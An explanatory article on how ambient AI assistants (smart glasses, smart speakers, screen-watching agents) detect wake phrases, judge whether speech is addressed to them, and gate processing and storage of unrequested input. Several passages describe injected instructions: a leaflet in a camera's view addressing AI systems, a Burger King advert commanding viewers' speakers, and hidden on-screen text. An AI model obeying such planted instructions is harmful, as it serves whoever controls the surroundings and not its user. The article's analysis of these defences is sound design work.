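# How ambient AI assistants should handle what they see and hear without being asked

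## What ambient assistants perceive, and what counts as being asked

An ambient assistant is an AI assistant that perceives continuously, through a microphone, a camera or a capture of the user's screen, rather than only when someone calls it. Its user is the person it works for, such as the wearer of the glasses, the account holder or whoever sits at the laptop. It also picks up the television, a visitor's conversation, the post on the table and the emails arriving in a corner of the screen. Nearly all of this is unrequested input, meaning anything the assistant perceives that no one asked it to process, in either a present request or a standing one. Most of it deserves no attention, but a little matters a great deal, and the assistant cannot tell which without doing some processing first.

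### Three families of device

Smart glasses have changed the most in the last two years. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 research papers on them, 103 of which appeared in 2024 or later. It also cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that shipments of glasses without displays were 139% higher in the second half of 2025 than a year before. The sensors are similar across brands. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates twelve models from September 2023 to June 2026. All twelve have between three and six microphones, and the published camera resolutions range from 8 to 16 megapixels. A more important difference between models is when those sensors run.

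Google's Intelligent Eyewear shows where products stand at the end of 2026. Advance orders opened in November at $395 and up, and regular sales start on December 10, according to TweakPC's *Google zeigte erste Gemini-Brillen ab 395 US-Dollar mit Fokus auf Datenschutz* (2026). The frames hold one camera, several microphones and a pair of speakers, with no display. Brown (2026), who tried a retail pair for half an hour, reports in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses* that they respond to "Hey Gemini" or "Hey Google", or to a long press on the right stem. The microphones therefore have to listen for those phrases while the glasses are on, but Gemini, Google's assistant, uses the camera only when the user tells it to look. Google says the directional microphones should not pick up other people's speech, according to Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered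 Smartglasses Debut* (2026), which relays the claim from Ars Technica. This is a statement of intent, not a measurement. Izadi (2026), in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*, lists face redaction and indicator lights among the privacy protections.

Meta is testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses that would collect much more data. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they would collect audio continuously and take photos every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask the AI about what they had seen or heard.

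Home devices are among the ambient assistants that perceive the least. Google says that a speaker or display running Google Assistant processes short snippets of audio in standby to detect an activation such as "Hey Google". The user can mute the microphone with a switch on the device, and owners of the Nest Hub Max, a display with a camera, can also turn the camera off.

The third family watches a screen, as in one research prototype. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) presents a test bed with simulated users, in which a model acts as a "proactive observer" on a mobile phone. The model receives the user's recent actions (navigation and app use), notifications of new emails, messages and calendar events, and the current state of the system. There is no wake phrase and no equivalent of a camera that stays off. Because the input is text, the model doesn't have to guess what was said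 in a noisy room, but other people wrote much of that text.

In these examples, the devices on sale sense much less than the prototypes, which sense almost everything within range. The gap seems likely to shrink, partly because an assistant can't remind someone about keys its camera hasn't seen.

### One evening in a kitchen

Suppose a user spends an evening cooking and doing a little work, with a friend there for part of it. The user wears super-sensing glasses, a smart speaker sits on a shelf, and a laptop on the counter runs an agent that watches the screen. The three devices perceive the following.

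- (a) A television advert speaks a wake phrase and then an order for a product. The speaker picks up both, clearly.
- (b) The friend, talking to the user, mentions a diagnosis. The glasses and the speaker are both close enough to catch it.
- (c) A leaflet on the counter comes into the camera's view. Some of its text addresses AI systems and gives them instructions.
- (d) The user leaves a pan on the heat and walks out of the room. The glasses have a photo of the pan on the lit ring, then several photos of a hallway.
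- (e) On the laptop, a spreadsheet formula fails three times. The agent has all three versions and all three error messages.
- (f) While the user is on a call, a notice arrives that a meeting in the calendar has moved.
- (g) From next door comes shouting, and then a thud.

Products with narrow defaults would miss much of this. The camera on Google's glasses would be off, so it would not capture the leaflet or the pan. A speaker in standby would check snippets of the friend's remark and the shouting for its wake phrase and find none. The advert is the exception because it contains the wake phrase, so even the most restrained device on the market has to deal with input (a).

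### Six stages an input can pass through

"Did the assistant hear it?" is too coarse a question for any of these cases. At least six different things can happen to an input:

1. Sensed: a microphone or camera turns it into data, or a screen feed delivers it.
2. Detected: a cheap check finds a pattern in it, such as a wake phrase or a sudden movement.
3. Interpreted: a more capable model works out what it means, by transcribing speech, describing a scene or guessing what the user needs.
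4. Stored: something of it outlasts the moment, as a recording, a transcript or a line in the assistant's memory.
5. Spoken about: the assistant brings it up with someone, aloud or on a display.
6. Acted on: the assistant changes something because of it. It places an order, sends a message, turns off a hob.

A gate is a step that decides whether an input goes on to more intensive processing, storage, speech or action. The gate between detection and interpretation already exists in hardware. Yuan and colleagues describe glasses in which a very low-power chip monitors wake words, motion readings and other lightweight signals while the main processor sleeps. The chip wakes the main processor only when it detects a sign of user intent or an event in the surroundings. Xiaomi's AI Glasses and the RayNeo V4 also pair a low-power chip with a stronger one. Engineers adopted this design to save power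 (the batteries in the table run from 160 to 660 milliamp-hours), and any privacy benefit is a by-product. The gate still matters for privacy because the chips in current glasses can't run the largest models, so interpreting a demanding input often means sending it to a remote server.

Permission for one stage does not imply permission for the next. A user who is glad to have the glasses notice the pan might also welcome a spoken reminder, but could reasonably object if the assistant turned off the hob under a stock that was supposed to simmer for an hour, or kept a dated log of every pan they had forgotten. Existing products already separate some of these permissions. Google's Web & App Activity setting, which is separate from the microphone switch, controls whether Google saves a user's interactions with its Assistant, as another Google help page explains. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025),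 a short policy paper on its glasses, distinguishes "active capture", which saves photos and video for later, from "AI features", which use the camera to answer a question in the moment, and reserves the capture light for active capture.

That second distinction is not always clear, because what the wearer experiences as interpretation in the moment may involve storage somewhere else. Fortune reports that contractors may sometimes review media that users share with Meta AI, after filtering to remove identifying information. So an image the wearer never meant to keep can still exist after the assistant has answered the question about it.

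Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, put a similar separation into a formula. At each moment $t$ the system computes

$$(y_t, s_{t+1}, \alpha_t) = F_\theta(\mathbf{o}_{t-\tau:t}, s_t, q_t; \mathcal{B})$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ is the recent stream of observations, $s_t$ is the context and memory the system already holds, $q_t$ is the user's intent, explicit or inferred, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the budget of weight, power, heat and network. The function has three outputs: feedback to the user ($y_t$), an updated memory ($s_{t+1}$) and optional actions ($\alpha_t$). These correspond to speaking, storing and acting, and a designer could forbid any one of them while allowing the other two. The survey's stated objective is blunter than its formula. It maximises expected usefulness subject to upper limits on latency, energy, heat, privacy risk and social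 disruption, and one limit on total privacy risk can't express a rule like "answer, but don't remember". The user's permissions, which the survey counts among the observations, would have to carry that.

Zhang and colleagues also give the best reason for treating storage and action as special. A user can retry after a wrong answer, but a false memory or an unauthorised purchase may affect the wearer and other people long after the observation that caused it. Their scale for glasses reflects this in its levels, L0 to L5, which are capture, reactive perception, contextual assistance, persistent state, governed action and a link to robots. The scale resembles the six stages, but it grades what a whole system can demonstrably do, while the stages track what happens to a single input.

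The stages also don't have to follow the listed order. Super-sensing glasses would store data first and interpret it later, if the wearer asks. An assistant can act without speaking, which is roughly what the advertiser in (a) wants.

### Four degrees of being asked

A user's request can be explicit, standing or implied, or the user may have made no request at all. An explicit request is one the user makes now about something at hand, such as "what does that sign say?" A standing request is one the user made earlier that still applies, such as "tell me if the oven timer goes off while I have headphones on". An ongoing task can also imply a request. Someone who has asked for help with a recipe has, in a sense, asked the assistant to notice if they add the salt twice.

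An input counts as requested only when the user has made an explicit or standing request. An implied request is an inference about what the user would want. Because that inference can be wrong, the input still counts as unrequested, even if the user ends up welcoming the help.

Companies already disagree about how far to trust that inference. During the demonstration, Brown held up an object and said, "Hey Gemini, what is this thing?" Gemini replied that it did not know what Brown was looking at. Google said the request should have been "Hey Gemini, look at this thing and tell me what it is." Brown had explicitly asked for an answer but had only implied a request to use the camera, and Google had decided that was not enough. In an example from Meta's policy paper, a traveller asks, "Hey Meta, will I get a ticket if I park here?", and the AI answers by translating the parking sign, though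 nobody tells the glasses to look. One demonstration and one illustration in a policy paper are thin evidence of how either product behaves day to day, but the two rules do differ, and both have drawbacks. Google's makes the assistant seem obtuse, and Meta's requires the software to judge when a question is about something in view.

The demonstration also shows that how explicitly an input asks for something depends on the stage. The same sentence can explicitly ask the assistant to speak but, at most, imply a request for sensing.

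Questions about the past are less straightforward because they rely on what was recorded before anyone asked. If the wearer of super-sensing glasses asks at ten o'clock where the scissors went, that is an explicit request to search photos taken at seven. The request can justify the search, but taking the photos required earlier permission, which the wearer presumably gave when switching the feature on.

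Earlier requests matter for the kitchen inputs too. If the user had asked the laptop agent an hour earlier to help build the spreadsheet, the failing formula in (e) would be part of an ongoing task. If the agent just happened to be running, no one would have asked it anything, even though the three error messages would be the same.

### Reactive, semi-proactive and proactive assistants

Assistants differ in whether they wait for a request before they act. *Proactive Computing* (2026) defines reactive computing as computing in which the system stays passive until the user formulates a request. Search engines and command lines work this way. Users keep direct control, but they have to recognise a need, put it into words and decide when to ask. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) defines a proactive system as one that anticipates needs, takes initiative and acts without explicit instructions.

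A semi-proactive assistant falls between reactive and fully proactive ones. It watches for events the user has named and responds when one occurs, so it acts on standing requests. The most similar idea in the older literature is context-aware computing, in which a system adapts to information such as location, activity, time or device state. *Proactive Computing* notes that many such systems remain reactive or follow fixed rules.

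A user who names events in advance has to think of each one only once, but still has to think of it. People easily think to ask for a warning if they leave a pan on, but hardly anyone would think to ask a kitchen speaker to listen for a thud next door.

*Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (2020) tested unprompted speech in a room shared by two people. One read or watched television with a sheet of questions to answer, and the other left midway. A device gave unprompted updates, in a different form each session. Participants could not ask the device anything, which kept reactive use out of the results. Afterwards they answered questions about the updates and rated the interactions. Standard questionnaires are a poor fit for such studies. According to *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, researchers have validated the System Usability Scale and the User Experience Questionnaire only in reactive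 contexts, and evaluations often overlook timing and users' sense of control and consent over actions they did not ask for.

Continuous sensing does not make an assistant proactive. A speaker in standby processes sound all day but is reactive, because it responds only to its wake phrase. Super-sensing glasses that record constantly but only answer questions about the past would be reactive too. TechRadar's *Meta’s super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* suggests the same prototype could remind its wearer about forgotten keys at the front door or supply the name of someone they have met before, which would be proactive. Both versions would use the same microphones and camera, so they would differ only in the rules the assistant follows. TechRadar reports that Meta's executives are not yet certain what those rules should be.

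## Telling whether an input was meant for the assistant

Even an assistant that only answers requests has to recognise when it has received one. Addressed input is speech, text or a gesture that the person producing it meant for the assistant. The assistant has only indirect evidence of that intention.

An assistant may be able to hear or help with something that wasn't meant for it. For example, the speaker on the kitchen shelf can hear the friend's remark about a diagnosis, and the laptop agent could probably help with the failing spreadsheet formula. Phrasing is also a poor guide, because a command may be meant for another person. With two people in the kitchen, the user may well have said "Turn that down a bit" to the friend standing next to the hob. An assistant that acts on it anyway has made a false activation, meaning it treated an unaddressed input as addressed. The opposite error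 is a missed call, in which someone speaks to the assistant and it does nothing.

### How a device detects its wake phrase

A wake phrase makes the speaker's intention easier to detect, because people seldom say "Hey Siri" except to address the assistant. The device still has to find the phrase in a day's worth of sound, and manufacturers split that work into stages. Apple has described its iOS 17 version in some detail.

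The first stage runs all the time on a low-power chip, which keeps only a short stretch of recent audio. For each slice of sound, a small neural network estimates the probabilities of 23 states: 21 for the sounds of the trigger phrase (seven phonemes, with three states each), one for silence and one for background. A hidden Markov model then combines these estimates over many slices into a single score. If the score is too low, the phone discards the audio.

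If the score is high enough, a larger model on the main processor scores the same audio again. Apple tunes the small detector for high recall, so it misses few real calls, and the larger one for high precision, so most of what it accepts is real. That order makes sense because a later stage can reject a false alarm but can't recover a call the first stage rejected. On a personal device such as an iPhone, another model then compares the voice with phrases the owner recorded during setup.

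The earlier stages only establish that someone said the wake phrase, and perhaps who said it. The last stage examines the whole utterance, including the words after the wake phrase, to judge whether the person was addressing the device. One of its models uses the number of competing transcriptions the speech recogniser produced, since a real request tends to give one clear transcription and background chatter gives several. Another uses only the sound, because speech recognisers sometimes "hallucinate" the wake phrase. A third checks the text for signs that the person was talking about Siri rather than to it.

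Apple now runs all of this on the device where the hardware allows. In its early design, as Apple described it, a server made the final check of the first words. Amazon also relied on a server, according to *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020), a study that took control of a first-generation Echo speaker and decrypted its traffic. One of the wake-word models on the Echo was smaller than 2 megabytes. When the local model accepted a sound as the wake word, the Echo turned on its light and began streaming audio to Amazon, whose servers ran a stronger detector and signaled the device to stop if that detector did not find the wake word. This exchange took one or two seconds, by which time the Echo had uploaded at least a second or two of speech, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. Even a false activation that the servers caught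 therefore sent a little of someone's conversation to Amazon.

### Where to put the threshold

Each of these stages produces a score, and the manufacturer has to set the threshold for accepting it. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined accepted anything above 0.57. It classed scores between 0.1 and 0.57 as near misses and uploaded nothing. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out over other sound. Apple's detector also became more sensitive for a short time after a failed first try, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says 'Hey Siri' Detection Briefly Becomes Extra Sensitive* (2017). This is sensible, since someone who has just said something close to "Hey Siri" and got no response will probably say it again.

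Lowering the bar for activation reduces missed calls but increases false activations. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) shows how unpleasant this tradeoff can be. The Samsung researchers collected 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which human annotators labelled 1,309 as unintended. That proportion reflects how the researchers assembled the data, not the rate in ordinary homes. A language model then re-examined each activation using the transcript and information about the sound and context. The system suppressed an activation only if the model was confident enough that it was unintended, so a higher threshold lets more activations through.

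| Confidence needed to suppress an activation | Unintended activations let through | Clearly spoken requests suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 44.7% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 74.6% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 97.2% | 0% |

The last column is based on only 100 clean recordings. Most of the real requests had background noise, other voices, a cut-off beginning or a similar problem. The filter did much worse on those, suppressing 21% at the 0.85 setting and 10.9% at 0.90. Few owners would accept having about one in five ordinary requests ignored in order to catch a little over half of the false activations.

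To reduce these errors, the researchers have the system learn from what the user does next. Saying "stop" or "I didn't ask you" suggests a false activation, and repeating a request suggests that the assistant wrongly ignored it the first time. The system stores a general description of the conditions behind each apparent mistake and gives it to the model later. At the 0.90 setting, the share of unintended activations let through fell from 74.6% to 59.3%, and the share of imperfect recordings suppressed fell from 10.9% to 6.5%. At 0.85, the system suppressed far fewer real requests but let through more unintended activations (56.8%, up from 44.7%), so some of the gain there comes from accepting more of one error to reduce the other. The test data also included some of the cases the system had learned from.

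### How often smart speakers wake by mistake

The two main measurements of false activations in smart speakers date from 2020, and both used television. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of audio from 12 Netflix shows to seven speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They used a camera to detect the lights that signal an activation, and also checked network traffic and, for Amazon and Google devices, the companies' logs. They counted an activation as false if the wake word did not appear in the subtitles around that moment.

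The speakers woke by mistake up to 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times per 10,000 words. Most false activations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture a sensitive part of a conversation. When the researchers replayed the clips that had woken the speakers, the typical false activation occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs, so it is difficult for owners to learn what to avoid saying.

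Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with light sensors taped over the indicator lights. They played 24-hour samples of TV shows, news broadcasts and speech datasets twice each, and replayed every suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers then confirmed that nobody in the clip had said the wake word or a related word. Over 13 days of audio, they found 100 accidental triggers for "Alexa", about one every three hours, 23 for Google's phrases, 9 for "Hey Siri" and 198 for Microsoft's Cortana. Many were near-rhymes, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Six hours of environmental noise without speech triggered nothing. For most wake words, the cloud check wrongly accepted about half of the triggers that had activated the device, but Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197.

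Apple's HomePod had one of the highest counts of false activations in Dubois and colleagues' American tests, with 51 distinct ones, and one of the lowest in Schönherr and colleagues' study. Different counting rules may explain part of the gap. Schönherr and colleagues kept only triggers that recurred on replay and excluded related words such as "Alexander", while Dubois and colleagues counted one-off events and would have counted "Alexandria" as a false activation. The programmes and probably the software differed too. Neither study is a good basis for ranking brands.

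Both also leave out false activations in which someone on television really said the wake word. The researchers treated these as legitimate, although no one was addressing the smart speaker in the room. In Schönherr and colleagues' news recordings, the word "Amazon" came up 62 times, 49 of them about the company and 13 about fires in the rainforest. Across all their English material, people said "Amazon" 67 times, and other sounds accidentally triggered that wake word another 67 times. If every mention woke the speaker, counting the mentions would double the published number of false activations for "Amazon".

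In a survey from late 2018, Voicebot (2020) found that nearly half of smart speaker owners said they woke their assistant by accident at least once a week, and 28.5% said they did so daily.

Detectors have improved since then, but the newer figures mostly come from companies' own recordings, so they measure how well a model sorts clips rather than how often a speaker activates in a home. *SELMA* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2025) reports that an Apple model detected the trigger phrase with an equal-error rate of 0.12% on about 130,000 test clips, compared with 0.33% for the best earlier system in its comparison. The equal-error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent in percentage terms.

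### From a false activation to a sent message

A false activation usually ends with a puzzled reply or a light going off. In May 2018, however, an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple talking at home and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said at the time that the device had misinterpreted several things they said. It woke because a word sounded like "Alexa", then interpreted the next words as a request to send a message and asked aloud to whom. It matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked whether that name was right, and took something else the couple said for "right". The woman who reported the incident said the device had not audibly warned her that it would send anything.

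The exchange contained two safeguards, a question about the recipient and a request for confirmation, and both failed for the same reason as the wake word. The Echo treated any speech following its question as an answer. A confirmation only protects people who know they have been asked something, and these people were talking to each other. A system listening for a name also tends to find one, because it picks the best match from a list without checking whether anyone gave a name. A safer design would check again at each turn whether the speech was addressed to the device, and drop the task if the evidence was weak. Someone who did want to send the message would only have to try again.

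Most accidental recordings went no further than the manufacturer, but they led to two large American lawsuits. In one, Siri users alleged that Apple had recorded private conversations after Siri turned on without "Hey Siri". A judge gave final approval to a $95 million settlement in October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, a page by Lowey, one of the users' law firms. ClaimDepot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* reports that an appeal was dismissed on November 25, and IBTimes UK's *Apple's Siri Payments Begin After Claims the Assistant Recorded Personal Moments* reports that Apple has started paying.

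The Google Assistant case took longer: Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that a federal judge approved the settlement on October 13, 2026, seven years after the first complaint. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations Google Assistant recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10. Google denies wrongdoing, and as of October 19, payments still had to wait for the court to enter a final judgment.

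The difference in payouts reflects how the case developed. In 2022 the court let device buyers proceed as a class on contract and unfair-competition claims, but refused to certify a class of users with recordings from a "False Accept". This left the people with the more obvious privacy complaint in the weaker position. The plaintiffs also alleged that Google's devices could activate on "alarm events" such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm. In those cases the devices would be responding by design to sounds not addressed to anyone, rather than mishearing a wake word.

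### Doing without the wake phrase

Saying "Hey Google" before every sentence makes a continuing conversation tedious. A button press, such as the long press on the stem of Google's glasses, makes it clear that the user is addressing the assistant, but it requires a free hand. Many assistants therefore keep the microphone open briefly after a reply so that the user can continue without repeating the phrase. During this follow-up window, the device has to determine from the speech itself whether the user is still talking to it, a task engineers call device-directed speech detection.

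Telling whether speech was meant for the assistant is much harder than spotting a fixed phrase. The same Apple model that had a 0.12% error rate on the trigger phrase had a 7.78% error rate on device-directed speech, about 65 times as high. Suppose people in a kitchen say 1,000 things in a day, 20 of them to the assistant. At the 7.78% rate, the assistant would respond to about 18 of the 20 real requests and to about 76 other remarks, so about four out of five responses would be mistakes. A real product would use a stricter threshold and would probably reject much of the other speech easily. Still, an error rate that seems tolerable in a follow-up window lasting a few seconds could be unbearable in an assistant that is always open to conversation.

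An assistant can use the speaker's voice and the recent interaction to judge whether an input was meant for it. According to research summarised in *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026), people tend to speak to devices more loudly, slowly and deliberately than to each other. They may stop doing this as assistants get better at ordinary conversation, which would make the cue less useful. Kim and colleagues also point out that "turn that on" and "do it again" can sound identical whether the listener is a person or a machine, so a classifier that considers one utterance at a time can't reliably tell which is being addressed. Their system, built at the company Attention Labs, uses the direction of the sound to suppress sources such as a television, scores the utterance, and then adjusts the score according to the recent interaction. If its confidence is below a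 set level, it forwards nothing.

On 60 hours of English speech with several people talking, the audio-only version had a precision of 0.89 (the share of forwarded speech that was meant for the device) and a recall of 0.83 (the share of device-directed speech that it forwarded). F1, their harmonic mean, was 0.86. Adding a camera raised F1 to 0.95, and removing the interaction history from the camera version lowered F1 to 0.57. These are the company's own tests, and it chose recordings with many ambiguous utterances, so history probably matters less in a quieter home. But earlier studies that the paper cites also found that context helps. In one, taking the user's previous query into account cut false alarms on follow-up requests by 20% to 40%. In another, which used video from head-mounted cameras, ten seconds of context improved results, but more than fifteen made them worse because older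 speech was often about something else.

Cameras help mainly by showing where people are looking. *BEARING* (2026), a paper on conversations among several people, predicts who is being addressed among everyone present, not just whether it is the device. It reviews evidence that gaze and head orientation are strong cues to the addressee, while knowing who spoke last is a weak one. A model doesn't necessarily benefit from those cues, though. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites a test on three-person conversations in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, identified the addressee 80.9% of the time, compared with 80.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Adding gaze estimated from video lowered the model's accuracy to 75.2%, and the test can't show whether the gaze estimates were poor or the model used them badly. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* therefore gives models the speakers'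 exact orientation in a virtual environment, and includes turns in which people face away from the one they are addressing.

People in a kitchen constantly talk to a smart speaker without looking at it, such as when they ask for a timer while watching the pan, so gaze is an unreliable sign of whom they are addressing. Gaze is even less useful with smart glasses, because the wearer can't look at them. The camera may show that the wearer is facing a friend, which is some evidence that they aren't talking to the assistant, but no direction of gaze shows that they are.

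The newest voice systems have to judge continuously whether speech is meant for them. These full-duplex models process incoming speech while they talk so that they can stop when the user interrupts, which means that any sound in the room could be an interruption. Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, a common test of this, has 498 examples. *DiffuPlex* (2026) counts 100 with background speech, 100 in which the user talks to someone else, 98 with brief acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", and 200 with real interruptions. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a case in which the user says "Hey Grandma..." while the assistant is speaking, and the assistant should keep talking. Only a real interruption should make it stop and respond.

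An assistant can react quickly to interruptions without responding to every voice it hears. The system in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) stopped and answered sooner after interruptions than two earlier models, Freeze-Omni and Moshi, and responded less often than either to side conversations and background speech. An assistant may also need to keep speech it ignored out of its later replies. *DuplexAct* (2026) tests for this, and counts it as a failure if the model quotes the speech, answers it or treats it as a fact or a task. An assistant could stay silent while a user's friend mentions a diagnosis, but fail this test by suggesting a low-salt recipe a minute later.

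Most of these tests assume one designated user and treat everyone else as noise. In *Duplex-MPE* (2026), anyone in the room may ask for help, explicitly or implicitly, and the model receives continuous audio with no transcript or speaker labels. This is closer to a shared home, and a model can't pass the test by responding to only one voice.

### An advert, a muttering cook and a child

A stricter threshold won't help with kitchen input (a), the television advert that orders a product, because its wake phrase is real and clearly spoken. Schönherr and colleagues found that Amazon's defence in 2020 was to recognise the advert itself. The Echo stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current adverts for Amazon products, and received about 40 new ones a week, while the servers checked a larger set. For live television, Amazon could look for a sudden peak of identical triggers from many homes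 and tell the devices to stop. That works for mass broadcasts, but it would probably miss an obscure advert that few households play at once. Fingerprinting also reduces privacy, because the Echo periodically uploaded its matches, which could reveal what a household watches.

Whether the advert is addressed input depends on what its maker intended. If it shows an actor using a speaker at home, the order wasn't meant for the viewer's speaker, and a response is a false activation. But an advertiser can also aim at the audience's devices, as Burger King did in April 2017 with a television advert in which an actor asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was. Even a perfect detector of addressed speech would have let that question through. The advertiser had no authority to use other people's devices, though, and neither does someone who plants malicious instructions in a device's surroundings.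 An assistant that can tell when it is being addressed therefore still needs another way to decide whose instructions to follow.

An assistant can also mistake self-talk for a request. Suppose the user, alone at the counter, mutters "where did I put the cumin?" The voice is the owner's, the sentence is a question, and the glasses may even have a photo of the jar. An assistant that works by elimination will conclude that the user is talking to it, since no one else is there. Kim and colleagues label speech as addressed either to a person or to the device, so a classifier using their labels would be pushed toward the same mistake. Self-talk needs its own category because it is addressed to no one, even when the user would welcome an answer. An assistant that answers is volunteering help and should judge its reply on that basis, without treating the mutter as a request or as permission to keep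 listening for the next one.

A child who tells the kitchen speaker to play a song again and order some biscuits is plainly addressing it. An iPhone may not respond to the child, because its voice check is meant to accept only the owner. Schönherr and colleagues note that manufacturers of smart speakers, by contrast, intend visitors to be able to use them, so a voice profile changes whose playlists and search results someone gets but not whether the device wakes. This seems right for a shared speaker. Ignoring the child would confuse whether the child may order biscuits with whether the child was talking to the speaker, and the child would probably repeat the request more loudly. The speaker can answer, play the song, and leave the biscuits for an adult to approve.

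## How far to process and store what nobody addressed to the assistant

An assistant that correctly recognizes that the friend was not talking to it still holds the friend's words in memory for a moment. It can then discard them, work out what they mean, or keep some version of them. Attention gating means processing, storing and exposing an input only as far as a purpose justifies. For example, watching for a forgotten pan justifies describing the hob every so often, but not transcribing the conversation in front of it. Exposure is how many systems and people could access the input, so a photo is more exposed on a company's server than on the glasses that took it.

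### Three reasons to gate, which can conflict

Limiting what the assistant processes and stores saves computing resources. *JOVE-ICE* (2026), a design for AI glasses, starts from the observation that every unnecessary upload takes time and energy, so it sends each request to the least resource-intensive of three tiers (device, edge server or cloud) that can handle it. Limits also help protect privacy, because a device can't leak what it never kept, and security, because text that a model never reads can't mislead it.

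All three often favour doing less, but not always. Sparing the processor in a pair of glasses, for instance, can mean uploading nearly everything. *Pro²Assist* (2026) guides wearers through long procedures by sending video, motion readings and audio from the glasses to a server over Wi-Fi. Privacy and security can also conflict over whether to keep records. If the leaflet in (c) had misled an agent, an investigator would want the exact image the camera took, which is a reason to keep images that a privacy rule would require deleting.

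Gao and colleagues argue that when participants want sensitive raw observations kept on the glasses or phone, this should limit where they are processed. Designers would then pursue efficiency only within that limit, which seems right, because otherwise a slightly better battery life could justify uploading someone's medical news.

### Small models that watch for larger ones

Wake-phrase detection is one example of a cascade, in which a small model processes every input and a larger one runs only when needed. If the small model uses $c_1$ units of computation per input, the large one uses $c_2$, and the small one passes on a fraction $r$ of inputs, the average computation per input is $c_1 + r c_2$. If the large model uses 20 times as much computation as the small one and receives one input in 50, the cascade uses 1.4 times as much as the small model alone, whereas running the large model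 on every input would use 20 times as much.

*LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes a wearable assistant that uses two models in sequence to process speech nobody addresses to it. The assistant listens to the wearer's conversations and occasionally whispers one to three words, such as a name the wearer has forgotten. Software transcribes the conversation and inserts a marker for each half-second of silence. At each marker, a model with 1 billion parameters estimates whether the wearer needs help. If it predicts a need, a model with 8 billion parameters writes the whisper, or ends its output immediately if help seems unnecessary. Both models also receive the assistant's earlier whispers, because without them they tended to repeat themselves.

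On 100 recorded mock interviews, the small model triggered 222 times and the large one replied 101 times, so the second check removed more than half of the proposed interruptions. A small model trained without information about earlier whispers triggered 530 times. Raising the share of stay-silent examples in the large model's training data from a quarter to half reduced its replies to 28, but also lowered their average rating from 3.68 to 3.43 out of 5.

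Fifteen people then tried the system in live conversations about material they had just read. They answered 37% of the prepared questions correctly with no help, 87% with the whispers and 89% when they could consult GPT-4o in a browser. But they began answering after about 5 seconds with the whispers, compared with 13 seconds with the browser, and found the whispers much less disruptive.

However, the cascade does very little to protect privacy, because both models read the whole conversation. The gate only limits when the large model generates text, which cut processing time by at least 64%. The privacy protection comes from running everything locally, on an Apple M2 computer with 16 GB of memory. Chen and colleagues also assume that everyone in the conversation has consented.

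### Looking when something changes

Agents that operate a computer usually take a screenshot, reason about it, act, and wait a fixed number of seconds before taking another. Event-driven sampling replaces the fixed wait with a check for changes, so the compute-heavy model runs only when the screen has changed.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, describe a screen watcher called NightWatch that does this in three steps:

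1. A simple comparison of pixels checks a stream of ten frames a second. When a frame differs significantly from the last one, it requests a closer look. A periodic check covers screens that are stuck loading.
2. A model with 0.8 billion parameters answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the page is still loading, or whether the button the agent is about to click is still there. It writes no text and only gives a probability for each possible answer.
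3. Ordinary code compares the probabilities with fixed thresholds and intervenes if they are high enough.

While the main agent is reasoning, for example, the code interrupts it when

$$\max_{q \in S} p_q(t) \geq \tau_I$$

where $S$ is the set of questions about new dialogs, errors and page changes, $p_q(t)$ is the probability that such an event has occurred, and $\tau_I$ is the threshold. Other thresholds cancel an action whose target has gone, or wake the agent once the screen has settled. In one colour-matching game, the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce a click. The watcher gave a probability of 0.97 that the target was no longer valid, and the code discarded the click.

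Su and colleagues kept the decisions in code because small models read the state of a screen reliably but make poor decisions. This also improves security, because the watcher can output only a set of probabilities, so an instruction hidden on the screen can't make it send an email. A fake error message could still make it wake the larger agent, which would then read whatever else was on the screen.

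The hardest judgment was whether a still screen had finished changing, since a page can pause halfway through loading. The researchers trained the watcher on recordings, using what the screen did next to label each moment as settled or not. On 100 desktop tasks, time spent outside the main model's reasoning fell by 33%, from 197 to 133 seconds per task, while the success rate stayed about the same. Total time fell by only 8%, because the main model's reasoning accounted for most of the time.

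On 49 web tasks with moving pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. That gain is shaky because the researchers' own version of the usual two-second pause scored 33.3% in separate runs, so two very similar set-ups differed by more than the improvement. The comparison with other ways of watching the page is more convincing. Rules based on pixels alone succeeded on 30.6% of tasks, and a model more than 30 times as large succeeded on 32.7%, taking 7.6 seconds per call.

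NightWatch helps an agent that already has a task, so it does not decide whether to offer unrequested help. But the same structure would suit the failing spreadsheet in (e). A pixel check could detect that a cell had changed, a small model could check whether it now showed an error, and code could count three errors before calling a larger model.

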